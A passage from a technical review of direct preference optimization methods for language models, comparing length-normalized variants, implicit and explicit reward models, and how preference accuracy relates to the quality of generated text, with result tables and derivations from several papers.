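The effect of dividing a reference ratio by length depends on the ratio's sign. If training lowers the likelihood of both responses, both ratios are negative and the division favours the longer response. Prignano and colleagues are therefore only partly right that averaging keeps the training signal from favouring shorter or longer responses.

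Whether averaging by itself improves on DPO is hard to tell from Im and colleagues' results. On AlpacaEval 1, which they used to choose their settings, length-normalized DPO without their penalty was slightly behind ordinary DPO for all three models:

| AlpacaEval 1 win rate (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.7 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 93.0 | 91.3 | 78.4 |
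| N-DPO | 94.3 | 91.3 | 81.2 |

The AlpacaEval 2 results are inconclusive because the paper reports two different results for N-DPO. For Llama, N-DPO's length-controlled win rate is 25.0% in the table that includes DPO and 29.4% in the table that includes length-normalized DPO. This 4.4-point gap is much larger than the 0.7 to 1.9 points that the penalty adds in the second table.

Liu and colleagues take a less drastic approach, length-desensitized DPO (LD-DPO). It counts tokens up to the length of the shorter response in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of any extra tokens by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the extra tokens.

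In the earlier example, the total reference ratio is 9 for the chosen response of 120 tokens and 8 for the rejected response of 80. Suppose the chosen response's first 80 tokens contribute 6 and its last 40 contribute 3, and the discount applies to both the policy and the reference model. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the chosen response scores 7.5, below the rejected response's 8. It scores higher than the rejected response only if $\alpha$ is above two thirds.

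Unlike the other scores, LD-DPO's score for a text depends on the response it is paired with, because that response determines where the discount begins. With three responses of different lengths, A can outscore B, B can outscore C, and C can outscore A, so the score cannot always rank the four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt.

| Starting model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | SimPO (%) | LD-DPO (%) | DPO, tokens per answer | LD-DPO, tokens per answer |
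|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.7 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 266 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 25.5 | 26.4 | 28.2 | 487 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 12.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 235 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 40.2 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 393 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 10.2 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 204 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 35.6 | 35.1 | 40.9 | 437 | 356 |

LD-DPO's answers are 8 to 39% shorter than DPO's, and its win rate is 1.9 to 5.3 points higher. The difference in length is unlikely to be due to chance. The win rates somewhat overstate LD-DPO's advantage, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for their own method. The best values for the three instruction-tuned models were between 0.3 and 0.6, so discarding the surplus text entirely was not the best choice.

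Their theoretical explanation of DPO's length problem is less convincing than these results. They find that the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the probability of the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But training changes parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability. The two factors cancel, as they do in Im and colleagues' argument about rare tokens, and the loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-likelihoods are equal and opposite. Length matters for a simpler reason. The change in a response's log-likelihood is the sum of the changes for its tokens, and a longer response has more tokens.

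### Several scores under one protocol

Most of these papers compare their own method with other people's. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead trained the same starting model on the same data with eight methods, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. The methods differ in their score and in whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down.

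Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, use the odds score $\log \frac{\bar\pi}{1 - \bar\pi}$, where $\bar\pi$ is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This score is an increasing function of the average log-likelihood, so the two scores always give the same preference accuracy, although training on them can produce different models.

| Method | Score | Loss | Summarization, 3B model: wins (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B model: wins (%) |
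|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference ratio | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Reference ratio | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Average log-likelihood | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Odds | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Reference ratio | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Reference ratio | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Reference ratio | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Odds | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

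On the summarization task, seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93% of 500 comparisons. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the seven are too close to distinguish. The differences were also small and inconsistent when a 3B model was trained on UltraFeedback, a harder task for a model of that size.

With the 8B model on Arena-Hard, results differ by type of loss. The pairwise methods average 20.1% and the pointwise methods 15.3%, and every pairwise method beats every pointwise one. If type of loss were unrelated to performance, the chance of the pairwise methods taking all the top places would be 1 in 70. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern.

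The effect of the score, by contrast, changes direction between pairwise and pointwise methods. Among the pairwise methods, SimPO and ORPO average 2.2 points more than the two that use a reference ratio. Among the pointwise methods, ASFT, which uses odds, scores 2.4 points below the average of the other three. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found no consistent difference between reference ratios and odds when they trained 7B and 14B Qwen models on mathematics.

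SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is the largest among the pairwise methods. The published intervals of about ±2 points overlap, but a paired test might still distinguish the two models, because both answered the same questions.

Tuning had a larger effect than any of this. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summarization by 43.4 points, so a comparison using the original version would have made the odds score look much worse.

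Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste a model's capacity. A pairwise loss doesn't change if the scores of both responses rise or fall by the same amount, whereas a pointwise loss keeps changing the scores in pairs that the model already ranks well. Pairwise training may therefore work partly because it lets both scores shift together, which is also what allows DPO to reduce the likelihood of chosen responses.

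### Judging a method by its own score

A training method has an advantage if the test uses the score it optimized. Im and colleagues, for example, measure every method's reward accuracy with a length-normalized reward. N-DPO also uses a length-normalized reward in training, but DPO uses the total ratio.

| Reward accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
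| Llama, N-DPO | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 |
| OLMo, DPO | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | 73.3 | 54.6 | 64.3 |

N-DPO leads in five of the six comparisons, but most of its leads are small enough that DPO might close them if the test used total ratios. The largest lead, on HelpSteer2, is also somewhat uncertain because the test set was probably small. All the accuracies on that dataset are multiples of 1/384, so it probably had 384 pairs, which would give an accuracy near 70% a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The row for Mistral is unusable because N-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback, 94.28%, exactly matches its AlpacaEval 1 win rate and is probably a copying error.

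*SimPO* reports that SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, with each method scored by its own reward. Both methods get the same advantage, but the comparison changes the score as well as the model. The result shows that the SimPO model's average log-likelihood agrees with the labels more often than the DPO model's implicit reward does, but not which model would do better if both used the same score. *SimPO* also notes that SimPO's reward always ranks responses in the same order as average log-likelihood, which is true by definition because the two differ only by a constant factor.

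The mismatch can also make a method look worse than it is. *SimPO* concludes from negative reward margins that the model trained on total log-likelihoods learned poorly from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. But those margins use the average log-likelihood per token. In a hypothetical pair of this kind, the chosen response has 80 tokens and a total of −80, and the rejected response has 120 tokens and a total of −108. By the total, the chosen response leads by 28, so the loss is close to zero and training on the pair barely changes the model. By the average, the chosen response scores lower, at −1.00 against −0.90. The model's poor result on these pairs therefore comes from testing it on a different score from the one it was trained on.

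Wu and Echarghaoui train on the per-token reference ratio but measure accuracy by the average log-likelihood, so their test doesn't favor the trained score in this way. Comparing DPO with SimPO would require both models' accuracies under at least the total reference ratio and the average log-likelihood. If one model led under both, its lead would not depend on which method's score the test used.

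## Implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same data

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs and minimize the same loss, $-\log \sigma$ of the margin. They then differ only in how a response's score comes out of the network. The explicit model uses the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, the vector of numbers that the network computes once it has read the prompt and the whole response. Its added output layer is a second vector $u$, and the reward is the inner product of the two:

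$$r(x, y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, relative to the reference model.

Benchmark results are mixed. On RM-Bench, DPO models beat explicit reward models trained on the same datasets, but on RMGAP a DPO model scored below several explicit ones. In experiments that train both kinds of reward side by side, the explicit one mostly does better, though not on every kind of test.

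### The same recipe on summaries

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained both kinds of reward on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds. They trained each model for one pass over the same 92,858 pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The explicit models ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs correctly. The implicit reward was less accurate at all three sizes, but the paper only plots the differences and doesn't list their values.

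Length can't explain much of this, because the median chosen summary in the preference data has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. The validation pairs cover 241 combinations of summary-writing systems, compared with 47 in training, so the test largely measures how well a reward generalizes to unfamiliar systems.

Huang and colleagues suspect three causes. The explicit loss acts only on the final token of the response, while DPO's acts on every token. DPO also has the constant $\beta$. Finally, adjusting an explicit model's output layer can change a reward a lot, whereas DPO has to shift many token probabilities.

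The third cause is easy to quantify. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, raising the implicit-reward margin by 1 requires raising the log-likelihood margin by 20, or about 0.6 per token if the whole change comes from one 32-token summary. A learning rate that suits the output layer may therefore be too low for DPO. Using identical settings makes the comparison simpler, but they may not suit both methods.

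### Within and outside the training distribution

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the two methods separately. They trained three models on each of three datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other preference datasets. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Starting model | Training data | Same dataset, implicit (%) | Same dataset, explicit (%) | Other datasets, implicit (%) | Other datasets, explicit (%) |
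|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
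| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On the dataset they were trained on, the implicit reward averages 76.7% accuracy and the explicit reward 76.6%. On the other datasets, the explicit reward is more accurate in all nine rows, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Its lead is less consistent when the five datasets are considered separately. For Gemma 2B, the implicit reward is more accurate in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, by at most 1.3 points.

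Lin and colleagues trained the explicit model for one pass over the data and DPO for two passes at a lower learning rate. They chose these settings because they gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so some of DPO's deficit elsewhere could come from the second pass.

The implicit reward's deficit matters when the reward is used to label new training data. A Gemma 2B model trained with DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. After two further rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, the win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward was used to pick the best and worst responses, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used.

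### How one training step changes other responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, look for the cause in the training dynamics. They examine how one step on a training pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To simplify the algebra, they hold the hidden representations fixed. Training then changes only $u$ in the explicit model and, in DPO, only the matrix that turns a hidden representation into logits.

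For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x, \bar y} \cdot \left(h_{x, y_w} - h_{x, y_l}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through that representation.

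The implicit reward's change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the inner product of the representations just before the two tokens by a coefficient. For token $a$ in $\bar y$ and token $b$ in the training response, with next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ at their respective positions, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\, q(v)$$

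Terms for the chosen response count positively and terms for the rejected one negatively. The coefficient is never negative when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, the coefficient tends to be negative if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, each answer is a single word, and one training step favours "yes" over "no". In the table below, $\beta$, the step size and the length of the prompt's representation are all 1, and the answers' representations differ only in one number, which measures agreement.

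| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward | Agreement in the representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.7 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| sure | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| no | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of "sure", which lowers the implicit reward of "sure". The implicit reward of "nope" falls by exactly the same amount, so it doesn't distinguish the two. The explicit reward correctly ranks "sure" above "nope" because the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes".

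Theorem 2 of the paper generalizes this result. If every response is one token long and the representations are fixed, DPO can fit the training set perfectly and still get exactly 50% on pairs of answers it never saw in training, because all of those pairs are ties and each tie counts as half correct. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the unseen pairs that the widest-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly. How many pairs that guarantee covers depends on the representations.

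Real responses are longer and share many tokens with the training data, so an implicit reward's accuracy on them need not fall to chance. Training also normally changes the hidden representations. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of a tendency than as a prediction of accuracy.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on longer answers with four small models. The chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both rewards ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

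An accuracy of 2% is far below the roughly 50% expected from a failure to generalize, and the exact wording may explain it. Both new agreeing answers begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers and none of the chosen ones. Training makes "My" a less likely opening, which lowers the reward of the new agreeing answers. The result still supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on the specific tokens, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

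### Rewording and changes of domain

The main experiments use six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with three seeds each. One set of runs trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning.

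| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback, implicit (%) | Trained on UltraFeedback, explicit (%) | Trained on RewardMATH, implicit (%) | Trained on RewardMATH, explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
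| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 83.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 60.4 |

When both rewards are trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward is more accurate than the implicit reward on the original, paraphrased and translated responses. On both the original and the paraphrased pairs, it is more accurate in all 18 comparisons of matched models. The implicit reward matches or exceeds its accuracy on mathematics and code. Each test set has only 200 pairs, and the published error ranges include variation between seeds but not variation from the choice of pairs. A gap of 3 points, as on the French responses, could therefore be noise.

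Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to rewording. The UltraFeedback results support this less clearly than the win counts suggest, because the explicit reward was already 10.6 points ahead on the original responses. Paraphrasing lowers the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French lowers them by 10.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. They argue that unseen test responses are themselves a kind of rewording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use other words. That is plausible, but it means the gap on the original responses can't serve as a baseline free of rewording.

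The runs trained on RewardMATH show a much sharper contrast. Both rewards reach 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit reward gets 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Models this small are unlikely to have learned to find nearly every mathematical error from 1,000 examples. The explicit reward has probably learned a feature of style that separates correct from incorrect solutions in both datasets, which would mean that it also relies on a shortcut, though one that still works when the wording changes.

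The implicit reward may lead on code because the reference model usually gives working code the higher likelihood. If training merely sharpens the policy's distribution, the implicit reward keeps that ranking. This would explain why it leads on code after either kind of training, even though neither training set was about code.

However, the implicit reward's lead on mathematics and code may depend on the small training sets. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit reward scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also consists of mathematics and code, while the implicit reward scored 71.7%. When they trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. These results are too mixed to conclude that implicit rewards generally cope better with new domains.

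The amount of data could also explain why the two papers' results differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The explicit reward leads by 10.6 points after training on 2,000 pairs, but by at most 2.7 points in the three models that Lin and colleagues trained on far more. If implicit rewards learn token by token, the gap should shrink as more of the test responses' wording appears in training. The papers' models and settings also differ, so training on increasing shares of one dataset would test this better.

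### Other explanations for the gap

These experiments also bear on the three causes that Huang and colleagues suspected. If the explicit reward's advantage came from using only the representation at the end of the response, it should disappear when the output layer uses the average representation of all the response's tokens. It didn't when Razin and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The advantage also remained when they changed $\beta$ or the learning rate for the same model, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Difficulty in fitting the data can't explain the advantage in their runs either, because both rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

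They also trained the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This score uses token probabilities and needs no added layer, but its accuracy is much like the explicit reward's, at 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities at all. The training loss was different here, so this comparison is slightly less controlled than the others.

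### What a low implicit-reward accuracy shows

On paraphrased responses, policies scored by their implicit reward reached 58% accuracy. The same starting models, trained on the same pairs, reached 69% when the score came from an output layer. The labels and the starting models therefore contained enough information for the higher figure, so the lower one partly reflects how the score was read out, not only how much the policy learned about what people prefer.

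This doesn't prove that the information is still in the DPO policy, because training changed all the parameters of both models and the explicit reward's 69% was measured on a different network. The direct test is to freeze the DPO policy and use labelled pairs to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's hidden representations as input. If the probe did no better on new pairs than the policy's implicit reward, that would be evidence against the readout being the cause of the implicit reward's lower accuracy.

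Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran half of this test in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They fitted linear probes to UltraFeedback pairs before and after preference training. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, chosen and rejected responses were harder for a probe to separate after DPO than in the original instruction-tuned model. SimPO left them about as separable as before. DPO may therefore remove some preference information, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The paper doesn't report the implicit reward's accuracy on the same pairs, so it's unclear how much of a low accuracy either change could explain.

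Without preference training, a model's representations may not encode preferences precisely enough for a probe to recover them accurately. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) argues that pretrained models already encode preference information, and uses probes to label further training pairs. But *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) found only a faint signal in a frozen 2.6B model. A linear probe picked the preferred HH-RLHF reply in 61.5% of pairs and a small nonlinear network in 64.9%, against 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. The implicit rewards that Lin and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF reached 71 to 75%, though with other models.

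Probe results also need checking. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for an evaluator that read both replies together. The preferred reply was always first in the test, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. Averaging over both orders lowered the accuracy to 64.7%.

If a matched explicit reward scores as low as the implicit reward, that is also evidence against blaming the readout. In the runs trained on RewardMATH, both rewards scored slightly under 50% on UltraFeedback. A few hundred mathematics problems provide little information about which chat response people prefer, and changing the readout did not help.

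## Preference accuracy and what the model writes

Users judge a chat model by the responses it generates, but preference accuracy is usually measured on responses from other sources. Chen and colleagues tracked preference accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses during DPO training. The two improved together at first and then diverged.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint up to the point of lowest validation loss, they measured ranking accuracy and the win rate against the reference model, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses to training prompts. Once the weights had moved a certain distance from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so the drop in win rate wasn't ordinary overfitting.

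In a second experiment, they varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its margin by a constant $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \gamma\, m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model. The likelihood ranks a pair correctly once the loss falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, this threshold is 0.693 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.127 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.018 at $\gamma = 2$, so a smaller $\gamma$ makes misranked pairs easier to correct.

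They trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction for values of 1.25 and above, where the reference model has the most influence. That range covers only four of the nine models and excludes ordinary DPO.

Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Length could also matter when $\gamma$ is small, because at $\gamma = 0$ the loss compares total log-likelihoods, much like the version of SimPO that produced long, repetitive text. Comparing response lengths across the nine models would help test this.

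The evidence is also fairly limited. With 500 judged responses, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Both experiments use one dataset and one size of model, and GPT-4 is the only judge. Successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent, so two measures that both improve early in training will correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

### Does reward accuracy predict the win rate?

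In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for the implicit reward. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (which replaces DPO's loss with a hinge loss), with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

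Reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for models trained with DPO or SLiC. Models trained with IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

As the policy moved further from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence between them, win rates rose and then fell. Many runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data, so a developer who waited for the lowest loss could easily end up with a model that writes worse. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a mild case, in which DPO's validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, but its validation reward was slightly higher after half an epoch than after one.

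The average implicit reward of the chosen responses is no better as a guide. If the reference model's earlier fine-tuning taught it to write responses like the chosen ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates first improved as the average fell, then got worse. The writing can therefore get either better or worse while the likelihood of chosen responses drops.

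Neither ranking accuracy nor reward accuracy depends on how the model distributes probability among responses outside the pair being compared. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, training on the pair A and B made C much more likely. This improves the model's writing if people like C best and makes it worse if they like C least, but both accuracies on A and B are the same in either case.

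### Recognizing answers the model cannot write

The clearest separation between judging and writing comes from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one can be very hard. In their comparison of implicit and explicit rewards, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on pairs of orderings of the same points, where the chosen ordering formed a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected one didn't.

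| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The figures are averages over three seeds. The model with the implicit reward generated no correct cycle for any training or test graph, even though every graph had at least one.

Their Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Suppose the reference model produces a correct response with probability $p$. Multiply the probability of every correct response by $K = e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. The implicit reward of each correct response is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of each incorrect one, so reward accuracy is 100% on every possible pair. The policy's chance of writing a correct response is

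$$\frac{pK}{1 - p + pK}$$

which is at most $pK$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $K$ is about 22,000:

| Reference model's chance of a correct response | Policy's chance | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 45 million | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 100% |

All three policies have perfect preference accuracy and identical margins, but only the last reliably writes correct responses. They differ in how often the reference model was right, and the ratio removes that information.

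If the implicit reward of every correct response is at least $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, the model's odds of writing a correct response must be at least $K$ times the reference model's. Perfect reward accuracy on all possible responses therefore guarantees some improvement in generation. But a test set contains only a tiny share of the possible responses, and 99.3% accuracy on it does not guarantee any improvement.

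### Why a correct likelihood ranking isn't enough

Ranking accuracy has a similar problem even though it uses the probabilities from which the model samples, because wrong answers can vastly outnumber right ones.

The points of a ten-point graph with a single Hamiltonian cycle can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Twenty of these orderings trace the cycle, because it can start at any of the ten points and go in either direction. Suppose a model always writes one of the 3,628,800 orderings and gives each correct one ten times the probability of each incorrect one. Its ranking accuracy is 100% on pairs of one correct and one incorrect ordering, but it writes a correct ordering only about once in 18,000 attempts. To be right half the time, it would have to make each correct ordering about 181,000 times as likely as each incorrect one, a log-likelihood margin of 12.1.

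Perfect ranking accuracy guarantees that the single most probable response is correct. But sampling will rarely produce that response here, and choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always find it.

In ordinary preference data, a pair may consist of two responses that the model would almost never write, as in the earlier pair of 120 and 80 tokens. Their order is evidence about the model's output only if the property that separates them, such as politeness or accuracy, also separates the responses the model does write.

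### Early tokens matter more for generation

Every token counts equally in a summed log-likelihood, but the first few tokens have more influence on a generated response because all later tokens depend on them. If a model opens with a refusal, it rarely goes on to give a full answer. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that DPO and SimPO do not account for this influence. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one and otherwise leaves the training method unchanged.

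| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, full responses (%) | AlpacaEval 2, equal length (%) | Arena-Hard, full responses (%) | Arena-Hard, equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 20.0 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 28.0 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
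| Gemma-2-Instruct, DPO | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. For both instruction-tuned DPO models, truncation lowered the benchmark's raw win rate, which has no correction for length.

Much of DPO's gain from POET seems to come from equalising length rather than from focusing on early tokens. SamPO, an earlier method, computes the reward from a random subset of tokens, so it corrects for length without favouring the beginning. It raised Mistral-Base from 12.9% to 22.4%, a gain of 9.5 points compared with POET's 11.8. With SimPO, which already averages over tokens, SamPO made no improvement, but POET added 4.2 points. That gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that early tokens matter.

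When applied to DPO, POET amounts to the length-desensitized method LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0$. That setting was not the best one for instruction-tuned models in the LD-DPO experiments.

There is a theoretical reason to think that the implicit reward of a partial response means something. For the ideal policy, adding up the probabilities of every way to finish the first $k$ tokens gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\le k} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le k} \mid x)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le k}\right]$$

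where the expectation is over the reference model's possible completions. The ratio for an opening is thus high if it tends to lead to good responses. Xiao and colleagues prove a related result, that training on ideal labels for equal-length openings leads to the same optimal policy as training on full responses.

Real labels apply to full responses, so truncation can make them wrong. Xiao and colleagues had models complete the truncated responses, then used a reward model to check whether the original preference order held. It held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases. They suggest that POET works best when this consistency is high, and in one comparison of three datasets, POET did lower the win rate on the dataset with the lowest consistency, 93.8%. But POET improved DPO most in the Mistral-Base setting, where consistency was only 91.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute that low figure partly to a mismatch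 between the model that wrote the completions and those that wrote the data.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, instead kept a fixed percentage of each response. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 24.9% with full responses and to 25.2% with only the first half of each. With only the first quarter, the win rate was 21.1%, so there was no gain.

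They also trained explicit reward models on truncated responses and tested them on RewardBench. Training on the first 40% of each response in one dataset gave an overall accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 75.9% for full responses. But accuracy on Chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on Reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Cutting both responses in half still leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model can still learn from length. Training on half of each human-written SHP comment also gave about the same overall accuracy as training on all of it.

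A test on generated text gives more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues found that a DPO model's next-token probabilities differ most from the reference model's near the start of a response. They then generated the first part of each response with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model. These responses earned a higher reward than those produced by blending the two models at every token, at the same divergence from the reference model. They warn that training that changes only the opening of responses may improve test results without bringing the model closer to human values.

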